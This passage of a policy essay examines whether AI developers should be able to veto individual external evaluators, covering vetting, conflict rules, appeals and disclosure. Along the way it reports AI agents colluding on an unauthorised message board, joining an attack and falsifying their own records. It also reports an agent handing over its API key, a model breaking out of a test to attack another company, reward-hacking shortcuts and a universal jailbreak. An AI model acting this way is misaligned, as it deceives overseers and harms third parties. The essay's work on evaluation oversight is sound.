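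The published report is still damaging. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also worked out how to falsify parts of their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed contained small falsifications. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they pointed out gaps in its data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts on the last visit.

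Readers should therefore believe these findings but be a little more careful with the passages that favour OpenAI, such as the praise for its openness and for the "excellent precedent" it had set. The praise may be fully deserved, but if worry about deterring developers affected any part of the report, it most likely affected the tone of passages like these.

### Hand-picked outsiders who contradicted the company

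Meta's study of the 2020 American election is a good test of whether a company's power to choose outsiders always produces a friendly team. Meta worked with 17 outside academics to study how its platforms Facebook and Instagram affected voters. Gary King and Nate Persily, who had founded Social Science One to connect academics with companies, recommended Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to Meta. Stroud and Tucker then put together the rest of the academic team, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*.

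Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the independent observer of Meta's 2020 US election research partnership. He watched about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read drafts, emails and the project's governing documents. In "Independence by Permission", published in Science in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't think other projects should copy the arrangement. He explained his view to the editor of Tech Policy Press in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

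Wagner's evidence on the choice of academics is mixed. He thought one could argue that Meta had in effect vetted them beforehand, because they already had links to Social Science One. But some were longstanding critics of Meta or of social media companies in general. The academics took no money from Meta, and they controlled the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results.

Stroud and Tucker also stood up to Meta. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, wanted to publish a statement about the first four papers before they appeared. Stroud and Tucker objected strongly, and Meta delayed it. In the statement, Clegg presented the studies as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner, the journal Science and some of the academics disputed this, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Science had also reportedly refused Meta's request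 to add a question mark to its headline "Wired to Split".

Wagner's criticism concerned Meta's other powers. The academics had refused to become temporary Meta employees, which would have given them the raw data but compromised their independence, so Meta's staff handled the data. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it didn't let the academics design new features to test on its platforms. It also steered the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and they had told Wagner that they expected these to find the smallest effects. Wagner noted that the recommendation could have an innocent explanation, since these experiments were also the quickest to analyse.

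One episode shows why it matters who is on a team even when everybody is honest. The academics working on one paper asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After Science had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project was working with. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld the option or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more. Similarly, an AI developer that refuses the one tester who understands its monitoring system may not have to conceal anything, because the other testers won't know which log to request.

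Meta disagrees with Wagner about independence. It wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". The researchers said they had the final say over the papers' conclusions, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. In Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023), Tucker called the findings a "huge illustration" of the value of opening platform data to outsiders. The same article quotes the conclusion of Wagner's commentary, that "independence by permission is not independent at all". These positions are closer than they sound, because the academics controlled their conclusions but Meta controlled which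 data and experiments they could have.

Other researchers are more critical. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* objects to industry control over social media research and discusses the emergency "break glass" measures that Meta deployed on its platform. It raises the problem that scholars who rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories produce findings that others can't properly replicate. A team of outspoken critics would have had the same problem, because anyone who joined the project had to work with what Meta supplied.

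The Meta study is reassuring about some hand-picked outsiders but may be too reassuring about AI testers. The academics had university posts and didn't need another invitation from Meta to stay in work, whereas someone who tests unreleased models full time has few other places to work if the big developers stop admitting her. Wagner also observed only the team that Stroud and Tucker assembled, so we can't tell from his account what a different 17 people would have asked for.

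### Refusals and comparisons that nobody has published

No developer or evaluator organisation appears to have published a count of the testers a developer refused. Brundage and colleagues describe a related gap, that outsiders can rarely tell from public information about evaluations whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. A count of refusals would help detect the first way approval can change results, if it included reasons and some account of each person's expertise. It wouldn't show whether an organisation had stopped proposing controversial staff. Detecting that would require the organisation to record its preferred team before considering what the developer would accept, and later publish how far the final team differed.

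No one appears to have compared approved and unapproved teams on the same model. In a fair comparison, a developer would give the same checkpoint, time and tools to a team whose members it had approved and to a team whose members an evaluator had picked without asking the developer. A single trial would provide almost no evidence about the effect of approval, because the teams could also differ by luck or because one included a brilliant tester.

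Suppose, as in the invented example, that approval cuts a team's chance of finding a flaw from 54% to 41%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would take more than 200 independent trials with each kind of team, by a standard calculation. If approval cut the chance to 27%, about 50 of each would be enough. External testers have only a few major models to examine each year, so ordinary testing will not produce that many trials. Developers could get closer to that number by planting known flaws in test versions of a model and counting how many each team found.

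## The reasons developers give for approving individuals, and how far they reach

Developers seldom explain in public why they need to approve individual testers. Transluce's announcement lists the grounds on which OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff (security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest) but gives no argument for them. The industry's Frontier Model Forum makes a fuller case for caution in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes how member companies work with outsiders. It says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that developers should share "only the minimum information necessary". But it discusses assessors mainly as organisations and doesn't claim that developers need a right to refuse a named person.

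Developers also cite trade secrets, export law, competence and staff time in contracts and negotiations. Each justifies some control over who takes part in testing, but the amount varies a lot. Sanctions law, for instance, justifies checking a tester's name against a sanctions list, but not rejecting her because she has criticised the company.

### The checks OpenAI requires for contractors

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) sets criteria for contractors who provide professional services to the company or on its behalf. OpenAI didn't write it for evaluators, but it shows how specific a developer's criteria for individuals can be.

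| Subject | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|
| Names | Send OpenAI a list of everyone on the job at least 15 days before it starts, and update it within 24 hours of a change |
| Identity | Verify each person to the strictest level set by NIST, the US standards body, or an equivalent |
| Criminal record | Search the records of every place where the person has lived or worked in the past seven years, as far as the law allows |
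| Sanctions and export controls | Check each person against the US government's lists |
| Location | Recruit nobody from places under comprehensive sanctions, in active armed conflict or under the US State Department's highest travel warning |
| Rival work | Assign nobody who is doing similar work for another AI company, unless OpenAI agrees in writing |

Most of these checks would give the same result whoever applied them. The contractor carries them out and keeps the evidence, which OpenAI can ask to see. An evaluator organisation could do the same for its own staff, and the developer would then know that everyone on the team had passed, even though it hadn't picked them.

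OpenAI has kept some discretion. It may demand unspecified "additional security checks". Contractors' staff also keep their access only while they are on an "approved staffing plan", and OpenAI does not say why it might withhold approval. Still, these rules date from June 2026, five months before OpenAI told NPR, in the report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded evaluation had no standards yet. OpenAI could at least have adapted these rules for checking people, and it may have done so privately with Transluce.

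### Stolen credentials and model weights

Evaluators are a target for thieves. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that could be reached from the internet through a Google login. The app was largely written by AI, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets software use a developer's models, and the agent provided it. The attacker ran public models with the key for three weeks, using about $600,000 worth of credits. METR's staff missed this partly because their large evaluations often produce odd error messages, and partly because the developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill.

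In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. Someone had warned METR that the attackers seemed to want money and might be after access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished test results. A second mistake had put some output from sensitive models in the same database. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. It believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

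Approving individuals would not have prevented either incident. The researcher in March had no access to sensitive models, so no developer would have had reason to vet this person. The May mistake was in how a database was set up, and attackers can phish even an employee with a spotless record. METR responded by separating its public applications from its internal systems, adding alerts for unusual spending and hiring a security lead. METR's account gives developers good reason to inspect an evaluator's security, or to insist that testers work on the developer's devices, as OpenAI does with Transluce. A developer could also reasonably worry about a careless tester, but METR knew about the carelessness before any developer did and cut off the researcher's access at once.

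METR already had many protections before these incidents. It explained in February 2026 that it checks backgrounds and references when hiring, and gives new staff mock interrogations to practise dodging sensitive questions. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what it writes, and colleagues know it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also holds a SOC 2 Type 1 certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls at a particular date. OpenAI asks its contractors for a Type 2 report or an equivalent review, which also covers how well the controls work over several months. Requiring that of evaluators would be more relevant to the failures METR reported than a veto over its staff.

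*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that leaks by outside testers are unlikely and that developers can probably manage the risks. It distinguishes between kinds of access. Testers who only send prompts see the model's answers and perhaps its chain of thought. Those who can also see log-probabilities, the model's numerical scores for possible next words, may be able to work out details of its design. Full access to the model's internal calculations could let testers reconstruct some of its weights, a risk developers can reduce by keeping the weights on their own servers or having testers work on site. The paper also recommends expiring accounts, access logs, escorts and personnel screening, but it doesn't list a right to refuse someone without a reason.

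Their confidence is based on practices in other industries, not on a count of leaks at AI evaluators. They also wrote before METR's incidents and before developers let in embedded evaluators, who may see far more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data. The paper's optimism is therefore more convincing for testers who query a model remotely than for embedded ones. Although the May incident came uncomfortably close to a leak, METR's incidents don't refute that optimism, since no sensitive information appears to have escaped.

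Testing a model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that shields its contents even from the computer's owner, removes most of the reason to worry that testers will steal its weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes such a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, the institute behind the four AI Assurance Levels. AVERI's questions and Google's weights both went into the enclave encrypted. Both sides had approved the code in advance, and a hardware check confirmed that the enclave was running it. Neither side saw the other's data, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results.

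With that set-up, Google would have little security reason to care which AVERI employee ran the test. But enclaves suit fixed sets of questions better than investigations in which testers interview engineers and follow up on whatever they find. Charnock and colleagues add that enclave tools require all parties to be online at once and still need to be more efficient on large computations. A grader also has to read the model's answers, which is a problem if those answers are dangerous.

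### Trade secrets that testers remember

Secure laptops don't stop evaluators from remembering what they learn. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who work for several AI companies could pass on know-how without meaning to, and Anthropic and OpenAI had a similar fear during the October talks that Reuters reported. For example, an evaluator who learns that a company abandoned a training method after six months can save a competitor the same six months by mentioning it.

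A conflict rule guards against leaks better than judging character does, because an honest person can let something slip. It might bar testers from working for a rival at the same time and set a cooling-off period afterwards. OpenAI lists cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, though press reports on its pilots didn't mention cooling-off periods.

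Developers can also withhold a category of information from every tester. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic keeps its model architectures from METR's team because it considers them likely to leak. This protects the secret whoever METR's six people are. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with evidence about a model's risks, so testers may not see that evidence. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed say they had been warning colleagues about possible new architectures that would make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Evaluators can't assess that danger without learning about the architecture.

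The prospect of deeper access gives developers a better argument for checking individuals than the ones they usually make. If a developer will show its architecture only to people it has checked, one vetted evaluator may learn more than six unvetted ones. Evaluators could reasonably accept strict vetting in exchange for deeper access, if the developer actually gives it. At OpenAI, Transluce's staff need approval and still get much less access than an employee would.

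The dismissals also suggest that companies aren't especially good at judging who will keep a secret. According to the Journal, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their messages to the researcher to disappear. The three dispute OpenAI's account and say the company never told them in writing what sensitive information they had mishandled. All three had passed whatever checks OpenAI runs on its own staff, so either the suspicion was right and those checks had failed, or the company misjudged people it knew far better than it could know an applicant from METR.

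Strict conflict rules can also do damage. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its Frontier Risk Report drew on internal models from four rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded, for the industry as a whole, that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge. If every developer barred its testers from dealing with rivals, nobody could do that kind of comparison.

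A cooling-off period for whole organisations would also rule out some evaluations. According to its *Updates* page, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A required six-month gap between evaluations for rival developers would have prevented the second. A rule for individuals would do less harm at METR, which already separates its projects.

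### Dangerous biological and cyber information

The tester's identity matters much more for dangerous information, because a helpful-only model will answer a dishonest tester as readily as an honest one. Charnock and colleagues also warn that poorly stored records of how testers got past a safeguard could help attackers.

A criminal record check would miss someone who plans to misuse a model but has no record, and a conversation with the developer's staff probably wouldn't expose such a person either. Government security vetting goes deeper, because investigators can look into a person's finances and foreign contacts and question people who know her. A developer could accept an existing clearance as sufficient vetting and rely mostly on controls at the testing site for the remaining protection. Testers could leave their phones outside and work in pairs, on machines that record every prompt.

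How much such measures need to achieve depends on the subject. A virologist qualified to judge a model's answer about culturing a pathogen probably knows much of it already, so the model adds less to her abilities than it would to a novice's. A helpful-only model with strong hacking skills adds a great deal even to an expert's abilities, because it can find new weaknesses and exploit them itself. The developer therefore has more reason to restrict what that model can reach during the test.

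A developer may also know something about a candidate that fixed criteria could not have anticipated. Its own monitoring might show that someone had used her account to ask for help evading the screening of DNA orders, or a security agency might have passed on a warning. Explaining the refusal to her employer could expose a source or breach her privacy. In such cases, fixed criteria and secure premises are not enough, and the developer needs some freedom to refuse a particular person.

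That freedom need only cover security concerns, perhaps with someone both sides trust able to see the evidence. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI has already agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. None of the published terms include a similar promise about people, such as that OpenAI won't refuse an evaluator simply because she is likely to find something unfavourable.

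### Export controls and classified material

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. Relying on the evaluator's paperwork doesn't relieve a developer of responsibility, so it has a right, and sometimes a duty, to check. But because the law determines who may receive what, the developer only has to check nationality, sanctions lists and any licence, not form an opinion of the tester. Evaluators can apply such limits as well. METR classes models with government restrictions on access as sensitive, in the same category as models with their safeguards switched off.

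A developer can go further than the law requires and still call it compliance. OpenAI bars contractors from recruiting in any country under the State Department's highest travel warning, which advises American travellers but doesn't ban doing business there. The rule would make sense for protecting customer data, but in biological testing it could exclude a specialist who lives in a country with an active outbreak and a civil war, and who might know more about the pathogen than anyone in California, where OpenAI is based.

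Developers have even less reason to choose the individual experts when testing involves classified material. A government decides who holds a clearance and who needs to know a particular secret. The Frontier Model Forum says that outsiders may be especially useful in "highly specialized or classified areas", where developers may lack the data or expertise. A physicist who checks whether a model reveals weapons secrets may therefore be unable to explain her findings to the people who approved her. The developer can require a clearance, but it has no good basis for preferring one cleared physicist to another.

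### Competence and staff time

Unskilled testers can miss dangers and, as Charnock and colleagues point out, overestimate them, which might lead a developer to delay a safe model. The Frontier Model Forum says the outcome of adversarial testing depends heavily on the tester's skill and creativity.

Mistakes by testers can also hurt outsiders. In August 2026 Meta said that its model Muse Spark had broken into another company's systems during a test. Its spokesperson said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an outside testing company, had inadvertently given the model internet access, according to a news story quoted by Willison (2026) in *6th August 2026*. Meta had an interest in blaming a contractor. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar breaches in tests of their own models. Meta could have guarded against this by checking the test environment before the model ran, but reading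 the testers' CVs would probably not have revealed the wrong setting.

The need for competent evaluators justifies minimum qualifications, and perhaps a trial task. It doesn't justify letting the developer pick the best candidate, because an evaluator organisation has watched its own staff work and the developer usually hasn't. When the developer has, the argument for approval is weaker still. OpenAI, for example, had good evidence of Apollo's abilities before their pilot. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) recounts that the two had already worked together on stress-testing OpenAI's training against scheming.

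Developers might also mistake familiarity for competence. The Forum values outsiders who bring methods from fields such as safety engineering, because they can reveal failures that the usual AI tests miss. If developers approve only people whose methods they recognise, they will tend to turn these testers away.

The staff-time argument is more mundane but probably matters in practice. Each embedded evaluator needs an account, a briefing and engineers who will answer questions. Charnock and colleagues write that companies may lack staff experienced in running the necessary safeguards, and that longer evaluations need more supervision and can delay a release. They suggest a single liaison and standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate everything from scratch.

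Limited staff time justifies a cap on the size of a team and a deadline for naming its members, such as the 15 days in OpenAI's contractor rules. It is a weak reason to approve or reject particular people, since teams of the same size take roughly the same amount of staff time, although newcomers need more help than people who know the systems. Approving each person also takes staff time, because somebody has to read the files and argue about difficult cases.

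### When only a few people can do the test

Even a fair rule can exclude nearly everybody if few people qualify. Suppose that eight specialists in the world can judge whether a model would help someone work with a particular family of viruses, and that four developers each want three of them within the same few months. Without restrictions, four of the specialists could each work for two developers and the others for one, which would fill all 12 places. If the developers then require a six-month cooling-off period before a specialist tests a rival's model, each specialist can work for only one developer, which leaves enough people for two full teams, with two specialists left over. If a rule on past employers also excludes two specialists who recently left an AI company, only the two full teams remain, and two of the four models go without this test.

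The cooling-off rule also has the side effect of discouraging independence. It doesn't apply to a specialist who returns to the same developer, so the easiest way for her to stay in work is to keep working for one company. She then depends on that company for her next invitation, which gives her a reason to soften her reports.

The shortage of qualified testers does less harm if a conflict-of-interest rule depends on what the tester sees. A biologist who scores a model's answers learns how good it is at virology, but she never has to see the training data or the source code. Rivals can test the model's virology once it is on sale, so a promise of silence until release would protect most of what she knows. Trade secrets are therefore a weak reason for excluding people from biological testing, where qualified people are particularly scarce. The danger of the information is a much better reason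 for checking them, but developers can use background checks and supervised rooms without excluding specialists who have worked with a rival.

Evaluators who read source code are a harder case, because they do learn things a rival would pay for, and the work also involves very few people, as METR's exercises with one or two testers suggest. Developers could make exceptions. Under OpenAI's contractor rules, for example, the company can agree in writing to let someone serve two AI companies at once. An exception keeps a scarce expert available, but it also restores the discretion that a fixed rule was meant to remove. If five of the six people who understand a kind of monitoring system have worked for a rival, the developer can waive the rule for the least critical of the five and refuse the other four, and all four refusals will comply with the published criteria.

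## Proposals to limit the developer's veto

A developer can keep the right to decide which organisations test its models and still have less say over which people those organisations send. In 2026 evaluators and OpenAI both published terms for outside testing under which the developer would still control access. Most of these terms cover what testers may see and publish, and they barely address how individual testers are chosen.

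### What evaluators and OpenAI have asked for

One condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 is that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, doesn't seem to meet this condition. Its owner, Accenture, runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict, NPR reports.

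This condition restricts the developer's choice of organisation. It could help individual testers a little, because an evaluator with no other income from a developer loses less by fighting a refusal. But neither it nor the letter's definition of an independent evaluator, which covers ownership, governance and income, specifies who picks the staff. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the Forum, is also head of governance at Transluce, which two months after the letter accepted OpenAI's right to approve its embedded staff for a six-week pilot.

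METR's proposals go into more detail about access. On 28 July, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, METR outlined what questions outside investigators of such an incident should answer, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. It wants them to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. In October it described how outsiders could work out the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR thinks testers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Reuters reports that METR also asked for timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

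The reported parts of these proposals assume that a team is already in place, but one of them would extend easily to the choice of people. If a developer turns down a virologist, she cannot test the model, so an evaluator that reports limits on access could reasonably report the refusal too.

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published on 29 May 2026, OpenAI asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports and how they checked that the result was valid. It says a report should describe the model and its settings, the tools it could use, its token and retry budget, how testers drew out its abilities, and how they checked for cheating and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI gives a shorter version of this list in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Neither list includes who did the testing or who chose the testers.

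The playbook's own examples suggest that readers should know about the people who did the testing. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Less suspicious reviewers might have published the higher figure. UK AISI's red teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and built a custom tool that carried the attack from one step to the next. OpenAI wants reports to describe that tool, but the skill of the people who thought of building it mattered just as much. The company hopes its recommendations will inform national and international standards, which could then leave out the same information about testers.

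OpenAI added some principles in September. Under these principles, as summarised in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts and disclose methods and conflicts. Assessors should control their findings, and developers should protect sensitive information. The summary doesn't specify whether "access" includes the list of people who will do the testing. If it does, an agreement made before testing would stop a developer from raising new objections halfway through.

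### Six limits on refusing testers

Nobody appears to have published a full set of rules for refusing individual testers. Under the limits in the table, the developer would still decide whom to invite, and most of the limits apply an existing practice to a new purpose.

| Limit | Nearest existing practice or proposal | Status for individual testers |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator names its own team | Transluce supplies its own staff, but OpenAI must approve them | Partly in force |
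| The developer refuses people only on listed grounds | OpenAI names three grounds for screening Transluce's staff, which may not be the only ones | Partly in force |
| The developer gives written reasons by a deadline | OpenAI's contractors must name their staff 15 days ahead | No known proposal |
| A neutral person hears appeals | Transluce can take disputes to a committee within OpenAI's own governance | No known neutral appeal |
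| The developer removes nobody during a test without a proven breach | None known | No known proposal |
| The report counts refusals | Evaluators already disclose lost testing time, and Apollo may disclose a refused attestation | No known proposal |

If the evaluator names its own team, the developer admits everyone who passes the agreed checks, without comparing candidates. The evaluator might still choose badly. METR disclosed in one report that some project staff had close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those companies' staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias". Banning all such ties would probably leave too few testers. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people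 with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. An evaluator that wants to choose its staff freely should therefore publish its conflict-of-interest policy and explain how it applied the policy to each team.

A list of permitted grounds for refusal would do little unless developers also had to give specific written reasons. If a developer writes "she holds shares in a rival" instead of only "conflict of interest", the evaluator can check the claim and perhaps fix the problem if she is willing to sell the shares. The list could also bar developers from refusing a tester because they expect unfavourable findings, as Apollo's agreement already does for redactions.

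The deadline for developers to answer would need to be short. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. A developer that took a week to answer would use up at least half of that. OpenAI's 15-day rule for contractors would be impossible to meet in that time.

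Evaluators could avoid the rush before a release by asking the developer to approve a standing list of staff once or twice a year. If the developer raised no written objection within, say, ten working days, everyone on the list would count as accepted. The developer would have to decide before it knew which model each person would test or what they might find, so it would be harder to exclude someone for pursuing an awkward line of inquiry. The evaluator would have to report job changes to keep the list up to date.

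### Appeals and removals

Researchers have complained about the lack of appeals before, over models already on sale. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish outsiders who test models in good faith. Stanford HAI explains that the companies' terms of service prohibited much of this research, so researchers risked bans or lawsuits. Lucas Mearian reported in Computerworld that the signatories also objected that companies could suspend accounts "without an opportunity for appeal". OpenAI widened its safe harbour in response to an early draft, so outside pressure can change such terms.

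In their contract for testing a pre-release model, the developer and the evaluator could name a neutral person, perhaps a retired judge or a former official with a security clearance. If the developer refused a tester, this person could read confidential evidence, such as a warning from a security agency, and tell the evaluator only whether it justified the refusal.

An appeal takes time, so it is more useful in longer projects. In a six-week pilot, a refused tester whose appeal lasted one week would miss a sixth of the work. The short tests before most releases would end before the decision came, so an appeal would help only if it concerned the standing list. The tester could start on less sensitive material while she waited.

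Removal during a test is harder to restrict because the developer sometimes has to act in an emergency. If a tester's password turns up on a criminal forum, the developer has to cut off her account within minutes, and no contract should delay that. But the developer could suspend her first and remove her only after showing the evaluator evidence of a breach. If it didn't do so within a day or two, she would get her access back, and the evaluator would get extra days to make up for lost time. If it proved the breach, the evaluator would choose her replacement and the team would keep her notes.

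The contract would also have to say who decides whether a breach has happened. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in the autumn disagree about whether the researchers broke its rules. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Both sides may be sincere, but only OpenAI had the power to decide. A tester in the same position would need someone outside the company to review the evidence.

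At a workshop in October 2024, Deb Raji, an AI auditor and researcher at Berkeley and Mozilla, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers that auditors face (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)*, 2024). One protection would be a list of people a tester may always contact. Transluce can already raise concerns with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. If Labenz had had the same right in 2022, his approach to a board member might not have counted as an indiscretion.

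### Whether a count would expose the refused person

Publishing the number of refusals is probably the easiest of the six limits to adopt, since the evaluator already has the figures. A recent disclosure by SecureBio could serve as a model. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, although at least 20 are often necessary under the Forum's AEF-1 standard. SecureBio received four days and had reduced the scope of its assessment, and it published all this in its AEF-1 disclosure, NPR reports. An evaluator could also disclose, for example, that it proposed five people and the developer refused one.

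The main risk of reporting refusals is to the refused person. If METR sent two people to study a monitoring system and reported one refusal, others in the field might guess the name, because so few people do that work. The guess would hurt her most if the report gave "security" as the reason, since future employers might assume she had leaked something.

A yearly total of refusals across all of an evaluator's projects would better protect a refused expert's identity, but readers couldn't tell which test the refusal had affected. A sensible compromise would be to put the number of refusals in each report and the reasons in a yearly summary covering several developers. For very small teams, the evaluator could ask the refused expert before publishing even the number. Refused experts should also be free to identify themselves, and some would want to. A researcher refused for criticising the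 developer might rather say so publicly than leave people to speculate.

The number of refused experts doesn't show whether the refusals weakened the test, so the evaluator should add a sentence on what the team lacked as a result, such as experience with a certain kind of virus. An evaluator might exaggerate this gap to excuse its own weak work, so it should also name the question that went unanswered.

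### Delay, narrower tests and lost invitations

A developer could obey all these rules and still keep a tester out. It could accept her on the last permitted day and then take another week to create her account. A contract can address this by starting the test period only when the whole team can log in. That works for embedded projects, which have their own timetable, but works badly before a release, because the developer may launch the model on the planned date anyway. If it does, the evaluator could state in its report how many days each tester had.

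The developer could also exclude an expert without refusing her, by changing the test so that it doesn't require her expertise. If it is worried about an expert on training methods, for example, it can limit the project to the finished model. The motive would be hard to prove because developers narrow projects for many reasons. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessment with METR would cover less than METR had proposed, but there is no evidence that it was trying to avoid any particular person. Evaluators can publish their proposal before negotiations begin, as METR did in October, so that readers can compare it with the final scope.

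Dropping the organisation altogether is the hardest evasion to prevent. The developer has no obligation to invite anyone to test its models, and limiting its power to refuse individuals wouldn't change that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants laws that require third-party evaluation and set out how extensive it must be.

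Limits on refusals are likely to work best in long, publicly announced projects, because dropping an evaluator from one would draw more scrutiny. If OpenAI ended its announced pilot with Apollo after an argument about one researcher, journalists would ask why. But if it didn't invite an evaluator to test its next model, outsiders might not notice, or might assume the evaluator was busy.

Evaluators could strengthen their position by agreeing on common terms, because a developer that dropped one of them for insisting on written reasons for refusing an expert would then face the same demand from the next. The AI Evaluator Forum could host such an agreement, perhaps by adding a question about refusals to AEF-1, which several evaluators already use. But Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations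 worldwide, and a developer needs only one credible body willing to accept its terms. Accenture, for example, does other, larger business with Anthropic, which gives it a reason to accept.

### Whether freedom to publish can make up for a veto

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence", according to Reuters. A developer might argue that a say in who the testers are does little harm if they can publish whatever they like.

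Freedom to publish weakens a veto because an evaluator can embarrass a developer that abuses it, but that freedom depends on the contract. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and a developer might well treat its reasons for refusing an expert as confidential. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. A clause stating that the number of refusals is never confidential would let them disclose that number too.

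But an evaluator can't publish what its team didn't find. The earlier example of 20 experts, five of them strong testers, shows how the two powers combine. Suppose the developer can bar three of the strong testers and, when the team does find the flaw, the developer's control over the text keeps readers from learning of it one time in four. The table gives the chance that readers learn of the flaw.

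| | Developer controls the text | Evaluator publishes freely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer bars three strong testers | 31% | 41% |
| Developer bars nobody | 41% | 54% |

With these invented figures, readers benefit as much if the developer gives up control over the text as if it gives up the veto, but neither change alone raises their chance of learning about the flaw to 54%. If the developer barred all five strong testers, readers would have only a 27% chance even with free publication, which is lower than their chance with a full team whose text the developer controls.

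The table also overstates the benefit of free publication, because it assumes that evaluators stop softening their reports once nobody can edit them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack said that worry about future invitations had affected their judgement calls, and they would have had that worry even if OpenAI had given up its right to redact.

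## Proposals to let someone else choose the testers

A developer that gave up its veto over individual testers would still decide which evaluators to invite, and those evaluators would still worry about being invited again. Several laws, bills and papers therefore give some of the choice to a government or an independent body. They differ in who picks the organisation, who picks the people on its team, and how much influence the developer keeps. Most of the American laws set rules for the organisation and leave the choice of individuals to private negotiation.

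### Licensed evaluators that the developer hires

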